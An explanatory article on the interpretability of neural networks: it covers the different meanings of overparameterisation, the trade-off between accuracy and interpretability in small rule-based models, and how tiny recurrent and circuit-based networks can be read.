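# Interpretability of overparameterised networks and of small networks designed for transparency

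## What do "overparameterised", "underparameterised" and "interpretable" mean?

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained model gets from its inputs to its outputs. Most of these models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters. A computer sets the parameters by starting from random values and making many small corrections until the outputs match a collection of examples. The resulting function works, but its parameters mean little to anyone who looks at them.

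A person can read a network with a dozen parameters in full, while the largest open language models have more than a trillion. A network's size can mean its absolute number of parameters or the number it has relative to the job it must do. A small network can have far more parameters than its data require, and an enormous one can have too few. Neither measure alone determines whether a person can understand the network.

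### The parts of a network

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting number is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the previous layer as its inputs. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, so a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output has nine weights and four biases, or 13 parameters in total.

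The training loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training examples. Training usually uses gradient descent, in which the computer repeatedly calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, then adjusts all the parameters slightly in those directions. Test error is the equivalent measure on examples not used in training, and it is the one that matters when the network is put to use.

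Most language models today are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which runs from the first layer to the last. Attention heads move information between positions, for example from a name early in a sentence to the place where the model uses it. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers are blocks of neurons that work on each position separately. Both attention heads and MLP layers read from the residual stream and add their output back into it.

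Three other terms come up often. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "inside a quotation". A circuit is a set of units and connections that together carry out one behaviour, such as closing the quotation. Ablation means switching off part of a network, by setting it to zero or to its average, to see what changes.

### More parameters than examples

"Overparameterised" usually describes a model relative to its training data. For example, a straight line has two parameters, and no line goes through all three of the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1), so a line is underparameterised for these data. The least-squares line, y = 1/6 + x/2, misses all three points. A parabola has three parameters, and exactly one parabola, y = 3x/2 − x²/2, fits the points.

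A fourth-degree polynomial has five parameters, and now there are infinitely many exact fits:

y = 3x/2 − x²/2 + x(x − 1)(x − 2)(c + dx)

The added term is zero at all three points, so c and d can take any values. At x = 3, however, the curve has height 6(c + 3d), which can be any number. The training data therefore don't determine the prediction at x = 3, which depends on the fitting procedure.

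One way to choose among the possible solutions is to prefer small parameters. *Deep networks are not too complex*, a blog post by researchers about their paper in *Nature Communications*, notes that in a linear problem with more unknowns than equations, gradient descent with a limit on parameter size leads to one particular solution, which does well on new data. It also reports that gradient descent has a similar effect in deep networks that sort inputs into classes, even when nobody imposes a limit.

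Statistics textbooks long taught that as a model gains parameters, its test error first falls, because the model can express more of the real pattern, and then rises, because it starts to fit noise. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, showed that error can fall again after this U-shaped curve if the model keeps growing. They took 10,000 images of handwritten digits and trained two-layer networks whose first layer kept its random initial weights, so that training adjusted only the output weights, one per hidden unit for each digit class. With few hidden units, test error followed the U. It then peaked at 10,000 units, where the network could first fit every training example exactly, and the predictor there was useless for classification. Past the peak, the error fell again and ended up below the lowest point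 of the U.

The interpolation threshold is the point where an exact fit first becomes possible, and the fall, rise and second fall is called double descent. Belkin and colleagues offer an explanation that follows from the polynomial example. At the threshold there is hardly any choice of exact fit, so the network ends up with a contorted function. With more parameters there are many exact fits, and a procedure that favours small coefficients can find a smoother one. They fitted ten points on a plane with 40 random units and then with 4,000. Both curves passed through all ten points, but the size of the coefficients (suitably scaled) fell from about 695 to about 159, and the second curve was visibly smoother.

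Larger models are not always better. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) analyses a solvable linear model in which error spikes when the ratio of parameters to examples is near 1. Whether error falls again as the ratio increases depends on the ratio of signal to noise.

When a network has several outputs, the threshold is near the number of examples times the number of outputs, because a network that sorts images into ten classes has ten numbers to get right per image. In another of the 2018 experiments, with 4,000 digit images and one trainable hidden layer, the threshold was 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden neurons. A network with 100 hidden neurons is very small by current standards, but it was overparameterised by a factor of two on those data. By contrast, an exact fit to ImageNet, a collection of about a million photos in a thousand classes, may take about a billion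 parameters, which is more than many of the networks trained on it had. Belkin and colleagues therefore thought the old U-shaped curve was the better guide to those large networks.

Parameter count is a crude measure of how much a network can store. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this capacity in bits. They trained small GPT-style transformers, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on sequences of random tokens. Random sequences contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only if it has stored information about them. The amount stored rose with the amount of data until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the figure only from 3.51 to 3.83.

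Morris and colleagues also observed double descent. Test loss rose as the training set approached the model's storage limit, then fell quickly once the data exceeded it. They got past the peak by adding data, whereas the 2018 experiments did so by adding parameters. The measured capacity per parameter varies between experiments. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar measurement on still smaller transformers and finds about 0.8 bits per parameter, compared with Morris and colleagues' 3.6.

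### More parameters than the task needs

Suppose the points in the polynomial example had all lain on a straight line. A fourth-degree polynomial would then have three coefficients too many, however many points there were, because this surplus is measured against the target function, the rule that produced the data, rather than against the number of points.

*Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (Goldt, Advani and colleagues, 2019) defines overparameterisation using two networks. A "teacher" with M hidden neurons labels random inputs, and a "student" with K hidden neurons trains on the labels. The student is overparameterised if K is larger than M, because it can then express much more complicated functions than the one it has to learn. Goldt and colleagues find this definition cleaner than comparing the number of parameters with the number of samples, which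 they call poorly justified for nonlinear functions. Their student was overparameterised even though it received a new example at every step and so never ran short of data.

Their results caution against general judgements about surplus neurons. With noisy labels and training confined to the first layer, the student's final error grew with each extra neuron. When they trained both layers, the error stayed flat or fell as the student grew, depending on the type of neuron. The teacher is a weak yardstick in practice because nobody knows it outside the laboratory, and for English prose, for example, there is no M to measure a network against.

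A third comparison is between the number of dimensions in a layer (its neurons, or the entries of the residual stream) and the number of features worth representing, meaning properties of the input that would help the network predict. Text has an enormous number of such properties, from "this is Portuguese" to the name of a minor footballer, while a residual stream typically has some thousands of entries. Even a very large language model therefore probably has too few dimensions to give each feature its own, but it can store more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Of the three comparisons, this one is the most directly relevant to interpretability, because a layer with more dimensions than features could in principle represent each feature with a separate neuron.

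### One language model, measured three ways

The comparisons can give different answers for the same network. *LongCat-2.0*, an open language model released in 2026 by the Chinese delivery company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion parameters. Meituan says it trained the model on more than 35 trillion tokens, or about 22 per parameter. Each token is a separate prediction, so the model has far fewer parameters than training examples and is underparameterised by that comparison, despite its size. Multiplying the number of examples by the number of possible next tokens would make the gap even larger.

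Estimating the model's storage capacity in bits gives the same answer. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 5.8 trillion bits, or a sixth of a bit for each token in its training data. This estimate is rough, because the 3.6-bit figure was measured on models of at most 20 million parameters and LongCat is 80,000 times larger than the largest of these. But the true capacity would have to be several times higher for the model to memorise its training text. LongCat is also a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters, about 48 billion, on any given token. Counting only those parameters, the ratio is about 730 training tokens per parameter.

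Other recent open models were also trained on far more tokens than they have parameters. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives 400 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, or about 42 tokens per parameter. Ai2 (2025), an American non-profit institute, trained the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on a dataset of 5.9 trillion tokens, or about 184 per parameter. Morris and colleagues wrote in 2025 that all contemporary language models had ratios of 100 or more. That no longer holds for the big mixture-of-experts models if you count every parameter, though they still have many times more training tokens than parameters.

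Addition modulo 113, one task LongCat might do, is clock arithmetic on a clock with 113 hours. There are 12,769 possible sums, and each answer carries about 6.8 bits, so the full table of answers holds roughly 87,000 bits. A network that only memorised the table would need about 24,000 parameters at the higher storage estimate and about 110,000 at the lower one. LongCat has more than ten million times as many. Memorising is also a wasteful way to do the task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, cites a small transformer that solved modular addition with a general method instead.

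So the same network has far too few parameters for its training data, probably too few dimensions for its features, and vastly more parameters than any single behaviour of this kind requires. This surplus leaves room for redundancy, where several parts of the network do the same job. Calling a language model "overparameterised" is therefore ambiguous unless the comparison is named, because the term is true for some comparisons and false for others.

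### What counts as understanding a model

"Interpretable" has a similar problem. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers used the word constantly but seldom defined it, and distinguished three ways a model can be transparent.

Simulatability, the strictest, requires that a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. What counts as reasonable is subjective, but Lipton points out that human limits keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. At one multiplication per second, a reader would need well under a minute for the 13-parameter network above and around 1,500 years for one token from LongCat, which has 48 billion active parameters.

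Whether a model is interpretable depends mostly on how much arithmetic it requires, and little on the type of model. A linear model with five inputs is readable, but one with 100,000 inputs, all of them nonzero, would take the same reader 28 hours of nonstop work. Lipton concludes that no linear model, rule list or decision tree is interpretable just by being one, and that a large enough one can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A decision tree with a million leaves may need only about twenty yes-or-no questions for any one prediction, so a person can easily follow a single prediction without being able to grasp the whole tree.

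A model is decomposable if a person can understand what each input, parameter and calculation means. A node in a medical decision tree, for example, might be "diastolic blood pressure over 150". The 100,000-input linear model can be decomposable even though nobody can simulate it, provided its inputs are meaningful, because each weight can be read as the strength of the association between one input and the output. Lipton warns against trusting such readings too far, since the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

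Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution; Lipton wrote that nobody could give comparable guarantees for deep networks. But the linear model's solution is unique only when the data determine all its coefficients. A linear model with more coefficients than examples, like the fourth-degree polynomial, has infinitely many exact fits and needs an extra rule to choose among them.

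Mechanistic interpretability, the field that supplies most of the evidence on large networks, aims to recover the algorithm that training has left in the weights. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish it from the older effort to build models that are interpretable by design, which has mostly meant small and medium-sized models such as decision trees and linear models. Mechanistic researchers usually take a trained network as it is and reverse-engineer it. They break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and test those hypotheses. One such test is ablation. If a proposed circuit closes quotations, switching it off should stop the model from closing them. An account succeeds if researchers can use it, for example to predict what the network will do on inputs nobody has tried.

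This resembles decomposability, except that the meaningful parts are not given in advance. Neurons and attention heads are the obvious candidates, but Sharkey and colleagues describe researchers' disappointment with both. Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated features, and attention heads can be polysemantic too. Finding the right parts is therefore itself a research problem.

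Simulatability is neither necessary nor sufficient for achieving the mechanistic aim. The small transformer that adds numbers uses a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers worked out only after it was trained. A mathematician can follow that method without multiplying through the weights. Conversely, a person could correctly carry out every step of the 13-parameter network by hand without knowing what rule it had learned.

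## Does a model simple enough to read have to be less accurate?

It is a common belief in machine learning that a model has to give up accuracy to become readable. The argument for it starts from a fact about fitting. Every straight line is also a parabola whose squared term happens to be zero, so the best-fitting parabola can never have a higher training loss than the best-fitting line. The same goes for any simple class of models, F₁, that lies inside a more complex class, F₂:

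lowest training loss in F₂ ≤ lowest training loss in F₁

Limiting a model to a size that a person can read cannot lower the minimum attainable training loss, and may raise it. In *Interpretability with Accurate Small Models*, Ghose and Ravindran (2019) draw the usual conclusion that a decision tree five questions deep is much easier to understand than one fifty deep, but that limiting the size often reduces accuracy.

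The inequality doesn't quite prove that. It is about training loss, and a model with lower training loss can have higher test error. It also allows a tie, and it compares the best model in each class, which training may never find.

A toy example from Ghose and Ravindran shows how much the training procedure can matter. They trained two decision trees on the same two-class problem, using the same standard algorithm and the same limit of five questions. Only the distribution of the training examples differed, with fewer from the edges of the input space for the second tree. The first tree scored 63.58% and the second 71.87% on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. The algorithm picks one question at a time without considering later ones. A large tree can make up for a poor early question with later ones, but a small tree has too few questions to do so. Small models therefore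 lose some of their accuracy because of the algorithm, and a better one can recover it.

### Three rules against 130 factors

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called it a myth that a model must give up accuracy to be interpretable. She pointed to a chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that showed accuracy rising as interpretability fell but had no units on its axes and no data behind it. Her claim is mainly about structured data, which means tables whose columns are already meaningful, such as age or number of past arrests. She argues that short rule lists and simple linear models often do about as well on such data as neural networks or large collections of decision trees.

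Her best-known example is predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years. Courts in the United States use a proprietary score called COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS, trained on data from Broward County, Florida, produced a model with three rules. It predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) gives average accuracies over ten test sets of 66.5% for the rule lists, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and 66.0% for COMPAS, with a standard deviation of 1.9.

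The COMPAS comparison is weaker evidence about capacity than it looks, because experts designed COMPAS using surveys rather than by training a large network. It is a black box because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin notes that, going by its documentation, it would be interpretable if published. The example shows that three rules can match the accuracy of a widely used product, and that both are wrong about a third of the time.

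When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition run by the company FICO, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards. Interpretable models performed just as well, and one won a prize. Rudin says she has never found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, though she accepts that one might exist.

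A model with few inputs also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. Rudin points out that if people filling in the COMPAS survey get 1% of the entries wrong, more than half of the surveys will contain an error. With 130 independent entries, the figure is about 73%.

The price of a small, accurate model is often a harder search. CORELS looks for the rule list that minimises

share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of rules

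In the recidivism comparison λ was 0.005, so an extra rule had to correct at least one prediction in 200 to be included. Checking every possible list could take impractically long, even for a fairly small dataset. CORELS uses theorems to eliminate huge numbers of lists at once, and it found the best list for Broward County in under a minute. According to Rudin, older methods that add one condition at a time may use 200 conditions when five would be enough, which can make simple models look worse than they need to.

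### When many models are nearly as good as the best

Rudin also offers a technical reason to expect good simple models. The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that very different models often describe the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model f in a class that satisfies

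training loss of f ≤ training loss of the best model + θ

where θ is a margin that the analyst chooses. If the best model gets 10% of the training examples wrong and θ is 5 percentage points, every model that gets at most 15% wrong is in the set. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of the whole class that qualifies.

Suppose a complex class contains 100,000 models, 1% of which are nearly as good as the best, and a simple class consists of 526 models drawn from it at random. The chance that none of the 526 is among the good ones is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or half a percent. Semenova and her co-authors calculate that the best simple model will perform close to the best complex one with at least 99% probability, allowing for random variation in the training sample. If only 0.1% of the complex models were good, the simple class would need 5,156 models for the same guarantee.

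The 2019 paper acknowledges that simple models are not, in practice, a random sample of complex ones, so it gives a second argument. If every complex model has a simple model close to it, and a small change to a model changes its loss only slightly, then a large Rashomon set will also contain simple models.

The case depends mostly on the second argument, because measured Rashomon ratios are tiny. Semenova and her co-authors estimated them for decision trees of depth seven on 38 public datasets, nearly all of them tabular. Even the "large" ratios were around 10⁻³⁹ of all possible trees. If simple models were picked at random, it would take more than 10³⁹ of them to have a good chance of finding one that was accurate enough.

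The experiments do support a practical test, however. The researchers ran five standard algorithms on each dataset, ranging from logistic regression (a linear model that outputs probabilities) to large collections of trees. Wherever the Rashomon ratio was large, the five accuracies were within about 5 points of each other. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) offers the rule of thumb that if many different algorithms perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and a simple model is worth looking for. The rule isn't always reliable, since the algorithms also performed similarly on some datasets with small ratios. A model 5 points below the best also might not count as "nearly as accurate" for some uses, such as medical screening.

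### Why noise favours simple models

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that large Rashomon sets are common in fields such as criminal justice and medicine because outcomes there are partly random. For example, whether someone commits another crime may depend on whether they find a job next month, which isn't recorded in the data.

Take a model that is wrong on 10% of cases, and flip 20% of the labels at random. The model is now wrong on 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% of cases. The variance of its errors, p(1 − p) for an error rate p, rises from 0.09 to about 0.19. In the bound that the researchers derive, the main term in the gap between training error and true error is proportional to

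√(variance ÷ number of examples)

so noisier labels allow a larger gap. An analyst who checks models on held-out data will notice the gap and switch to a simpler class. In that class a larger fraction of the models are close to the best, because adding complexity creates bad models faster than good ones.

The researchers checked these steps separately. On four datasets, the tree depth that did best on held-out data fell as they added noise. On 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio fell as they allowed more complex trees or linear models. When they flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets while keeping the class of trees fixed, the number of trees in the Rashomon set rose on average. They say the evidence linking noise to larger sets is mostly experimental, without tight theoretical bounds.

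The ratio compares models in a simple class only with the best model in that class, so a high ratio doesn't show that they match complex models. The comparison with complex models comes from the held-out data that led the analyst to choose the simple class. Simplifying is also just one response to overfitting. An analyst who tries only small and medium-sized models could miss the second fall in test error that Belkin and colleagues found in larger ones.

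### Images, sound and text

These arguments weaken when individual inputs have no meaning on their own. Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm makes a difference for images and speech, where the inputs are pixels or sound files. By the rule of thumb above, that is a sign of a small Rashomon set. A rule such as "more than three priors" works because somebody has already turned a person's criminal history into a count. A similar rule about a single pixel could not identify a dog, because the dog may be anywhere in the picture. The model has to build its own features first, which takes capacity. Text has the same problem, since what a word contributes depends on the words around it.

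The noise argument is also weaker for images and text. A photograph usually contains nearly everything needed to label it, so the label is less random. The next word of a text is often very hard to predict, but language models train on trillions of examples. The number of examples is in the denominator of the expression above, so with enough of them the analyst has little reason to simplify, even if the data are very noisy.

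For images, Rudin proposes making part of the computation readable without making the network small. She describes a bird classifier whose last stage compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images and uses a weighted sum of the similarities to choose a label. It might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of clay-coloured sparrows in the training images. Such networks were about as accurate as the ones they were built from. But the comparison stage relies on an ordinary deep network, and the layers that determine what counts as similar are no easier to read than before.

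Carmichael, Moon and Jacobs (2021), in *Learning Interpretable Models Through Multi-Objective NAS*, measured a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in image networks. They ran an automated search over network designs, scoring each network on accuracy and on separation, which is how much its average activations differed between classes of image. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, searching for accuracy alone produced networks with a median accuracy of 84.3% and a median separation score of 0.077. Searching for both raised the median separation score to 0.196 but lowered the median accuracy to 74.6%. The most accurate network in each search reached about 88%, but it may not have had a high separation score. Separation is also only a proxy for interpretability, since a network can distinguish dogs from ships by a method nobody understands. For language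 models, the most direct measurements come from transformers trained with nearly all their weights at zero.

### Do people make better decisions with a readable model?

A simple model may not help the person using it, even when it is just as accurate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In four experiments, with 1,250, 750, 1,000 and 800 participants recruited online, they asked people to estimate apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear model.

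In the first experiment, the model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants either saw its coefficients or saw only its predictions. A fifth group had no model. The visible two-input model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a constant. On the ordinary apartments, all the versions gave the same rounded predictions, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented. Participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

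People who saw the two-input model with its coefficients guessed its predictions most accurately, so it was the most simulatable by this measure. Those who saw all eight coefficients of the larger model guessed least accurately, worse even than people who saw no coefficients. But understanding the two-input model didn't lead people to use it better. They followed its predictions no more closely than others followed those of the eight-input model with hidden coefficients, although most would have done better by accepting the predictions.

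The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high, because it added the same amount for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

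In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and visible coefficients no longer made them worse at correcting it. The researchers suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the odd floor plan, and that guessing the model's output first had anchored them to a high number. In the fourth experiment, they dropped the step of guessing the model's output and warned half the participants that the apartment was unusual. Visible coefficients again made people worse at correcting the model when there was no warning, but made no significant difference when there was one.

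The participants used linear models with at most eight inputs, so the results don't show whether network size matters. They were also members of the public, and a specialist debugging a model might behave differently. The researchers, for example, knew from reading the model's coefficients that it would predict badly for an apartment with too many bathrooms.

### Which explanations a computer can find

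A computer can find some explanations without a person having to work them out. A bank's computer, for example, could work out what a rejected applicant would need to change. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, therefore compared types of model by how hard it is to compute such answers. They considered models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output.

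Suppose a linear model scores loan applicants by adding 4 points for a steady job, 3 for owning a home and 2 for savings, and subtracting 5 for a recent default. Applicants need at least 6 points for approval. One applicant has savings and a recent default, but has no steady job and doesn't own a home, so the score is 2 − 5 = −3. What is the smallest number of changes that would get the loan approved?

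Each change adds a fixed number of points: 5 for removing the default, 4 for getting a job and 3 for owning a home. The computer sorts the changes by value and applies the largest first. Removing the default brings the score to 2, which is too low, and adding a job brings it to 6, which is enough. The minimum is therefore two changes. The method works for any linear model of this kind and stays fast with thousands of inputs.

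In a neural network with a hidden layer, the effect of one change can depend on the others. Getting a job might matter only if the default is gone, because a neuron that combines the two otherwise outputs zero. The computer can no longer rank the changes one by one and may have to test combinations. With 50 inputs, there are about 10 billion ways to change exactly ten of them. Barceló and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete for neural networks, so no fast method exists for all cases unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

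They did the same for three other questions. In the table, "fast" means that the time needed grows no faster than a polynomial in the model's size. The other entries are standard classes of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

| Question about one decision | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
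| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete (believed harder than NP) |
| Does this particular set of inputs guarantee it? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| With some inputs unknown, how many ways of filling them in give a "yes"? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Neural networks are never easier than trees or linear models, which fits the common view that they are less interpretable. Neither trees nor linear models are easier overall. Even in the last row, linear models have an advantage over networks, because a computer can quickly approximate the count for a linear model but, under standard assumptions, not for a network. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach from single decisions to a model's overall logic.

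Barceló and colleagues don't claim that this is the right definition of interpretability. It differs sharply from simulatability, since even a linear model with 100,000 inputs counts as easy to explain under it. The results in the table are for the worst case, so a particular trained network may be much easier to explain.

Depth matters less than one might expect, because the problems are already hard for networks with only a few layers. The researchers needed a finer measure of difficulty and some further assumptions to show that networks with 6 layers are easier to explain than networks with 36. The search grows very quickly with the number of inputs. The 13-parameter network described earlier has two inputs, so if both are yes-or-no, there are only four possible cases, and anyone can answer every question in the table by writing them out.

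## What has been learned from neural networks of a few units?

Some researchers keep a network so small that people can understand the trained network without a separate explanation. If it has only one unit, a single graph can show its response to every kind of input in every state.

To find out how an animal learns from rewards, psychologists and neuroscientists fit a model to its choices and then study the model. Their usual models are short equations written by hand, which can contain only the strategies that somebody thought to include. A large neural network can learn other strategies, but it is hard to interpret. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) looked for models that could learn such strategies and still be interpreted, using networks that often had just one to four units.

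### Predicting an animal's next choice

In one of their datasets, two monkeys made 15,500 choices between two options. One option gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and at an unpredictable point in each block of 80 trials the two swapped. A standard hand-written model of this task keeps a value Q for each option and updates the chosen one after every trial:

new Q = Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is 1 for a reward and 0 for none, and α is the learning rate. With α = 0.2, a value of 0.5 rises to 0.6 after a reward and falls to 0.4 without one. The model then uses the difference between the two values to calculate the probability of choosing each option.

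Ji-An and colleagues replaced this rule with a recurrent network, which carries its state over from one trial to the next. They used gated recurrent units, which update their state like this:

new state = (1 − z) × n + z × old state

The network uses the old state and the latest action and reward to calculate a candidate value n and two gates. The first gate, z, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old state is kept. The second controls how strongly the old state affects n. Training adjusts the weights in these calculations until the network gives high probabilities to the choices the animal made.

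The one-unit networks had a separate set of nine parameters for each of the four kinds of trial in the monkeys' task (either option, rewarded or not). That makes 36 parameters, plus the output weights, compared with between two and ten in the hand-written models. The network is still readable because its whole memory of past trials is a single number, as in the simplest hand-written models, and the additional parameters only make the rule for updating that number more flexible.

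The researchers compared the networks with more than 30 hand-written models, scoring each on trials held out from fitting. The tiny networks predicted choices better than every hand-written model in all the animal datasets, although the improvement was sometimes modest. Two units were enough for the monkeys and for rats in a second task, four were best for mice in a harder one, and larger networks did no better.

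Because the networks are flexible, they need more data. They needed 500 to 3,000 trials per animal to outperform the hand-written models. Human participants usually complete only 150 to 200 trials, so the researchers first trained a "teacher" network on data from many people. They then trained a small "student" network for each person to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for that person. This method, called distillation, reduced the number of trials needed from 3,000 to 350 in a test on one mouse.

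Distilled networks modelled nearly 3,900 people in three tasks, and those with 5 to 20 units predicted best. A 20-unit network of this type has at least 1,200 weights between its units, several times the number of choices each person made. Although small, it is therefore overparameterised relative to one person's data, and it depends on what the teacher network learned from everyone else.

### Reading a one-unit network from a graph

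To read a one-unit network, Ji-An and colleagues describe its state by the log odds of choosing option A over option B:

L = log(probability of A ÷ probability of B)

At L = 0 the two options are equally likely, and at L = 2 the probability of A is 88%. The researchers plot the change in L against L, with one curve for each of the four kinds of trial in the monkeys' task.

A point where a curve crosses zero is a fixed point, because a trial of that kind leaves the preference L unchanged there. The fixed point is stable if the curve's slope there is between −2 and 0. With such a slope, if L is slightly above the fixed point, the change is negative, and even if it overshoots, L ends up closer to the fixed point than before.

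A hand-written model with a constant learning rate gives a straight line:

change in L = α(L* − L)

where L* is the fixed point. With α = 0.3 and L* = 2, a reward for A raises L by 0.6 if the animal was indifferent, and by 1.2 if it strongly preferred B (L = −2). The more surprising the reward, the larger the change. An ideal statistical reasoner, which works out the probability that the options have swapped, gives a different picture. A surprising reward hardly changes its mind when it is already confident, and it treats a failure with A exactly like a success with B.

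The network fitted to one monkey's choices was closer to the simple learning rule. Surprising rewards had large effects, and failures moved the preference towards indifference, not towards the other option. But the curves were not straight lines, so the learning rate depended on the current preference. None of the hand-written models allowed for this.

The method also revealed a strategy that Ji-An and colleagues had not found in the literature. In the rats' task, option A usually leads to one place and option B to another, but sometimes the destinations are swapped. Suppose a rat chooses A, ends up where B usually leads, and finds a reward there. An animal that repeats what worked should now prefer A, and one that understands the task should prefer B. In the one-unit networks fitted to several rats and mice, this kind of reward instead moved the preference towards indifference. The effect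 was stronger in animals that did better at the task, with a correlation of 0.62.

A two-unit network needs a map instead of a curve. Each point on the map is a pair of values for the two units, and an arrow shows where the next trial will move it. For one monkey, the arrows after failures pointed towards the diagonal, where the two options have equal value. The researchers wrote this down as a new rule for the chosen option after a failure:

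new Q = Q + α₀(Q of the other option − Q)

Suppose the chosen option has a value of 0.2, the other has 0.6, and α₀ is 0.25. The failure then raises the value of the chosen option to 0.3, whereas the older rule would lower it. Under the new rule, a failure always narrows the gap between the options but never reverses it. The researchers put this rule into a hand-written model, an equation with a handful of parameters. It predicted better than versions in which values fade to zero, and nearly as well as the two-unit network.

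A network with more than two units cannot be pictured completely, so the researchers approximated the change in each unit as a weighted sum of the current values. They used this method to interpret three- and four-unit networks for the human tasks, although larger networks predicted best. Even in these simple tasks, they gave up some accuracy to get a model they could interpret.

The graphs can also help with larger networks. Ji-An and colleagues trained a 48-unit network to maximise its rewards in a version of the rats' task. Other researchers had concluded from the behaviour of similar networks that those networks planned with a model of the task's transitions. Plotting the change in log odds showed that the 48-unit network behaved much more like the ideal statistical reasoner, using one main variable. That reasoner would give a single curve, but the network gave several parallel ones because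 its response also depended on the history of its inputs. The graph made the network understandable because its behaviour was nearly one-dimensional, but it did not show what each unit did.

### Nineteen neurons behind a camera

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020), in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, tested a small network on keeping a car in its lane using camera images, a task with much richer inputs than choosing between two options. The network's design borrows from the nervous system of a roundworm. It has 19 control neurons, and 253 connections link them to one another and to 32 input features.

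Hasani claimed in AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020) that the researchers could identify the role of every cell in any driving decision, and that this was impossible for larger deep-learning models. The small network also performed well on the road. A much larger LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, did best in a passive test but failed to drive properly when the researchers disturbed its input. Synced (2020) reported that the new control network was 970 times sparser than the LSTM's.

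However, the 19 neurons never receive the camera image. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over a picture, first turns the pixels into the 32 features. According to MIT CSAIL's *New deep learning models require fewer neurons*, the whole system has 75,000 trainable parameters. The control part can account for very few of them. A summary of *Neural Circuit Policies Enabling Auditable Autonomy* gives the equation for its neurons, which suggests about three parameters per neuron and about four per connection:

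19 × 3 + 253 × 4 = 1,069

That is about 1.4% of the total. Even with ten parameters per connection, the share would be less than 4%. Nearly all the parameters are in the image-processing layers, and the features they produce have no names. An engineer can follow how feature 17 affects the steering, but to learn what feature 17 detects, they would have to analyse a network of about 74,000 parameters. Hasani also said the system concentrated on the kerb and the horizon. Knowing this is useful, but it doesn't explain what the network calculates from those parts of the picture.

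Later work was more cautious even about the control neurons. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) pointed out that it can be hard to tell what behaviour a neuron's response stands for, even in a model with few neurons. It proposed that each neuron's responses also need to be described in terms of the strategy the neuron has learned.

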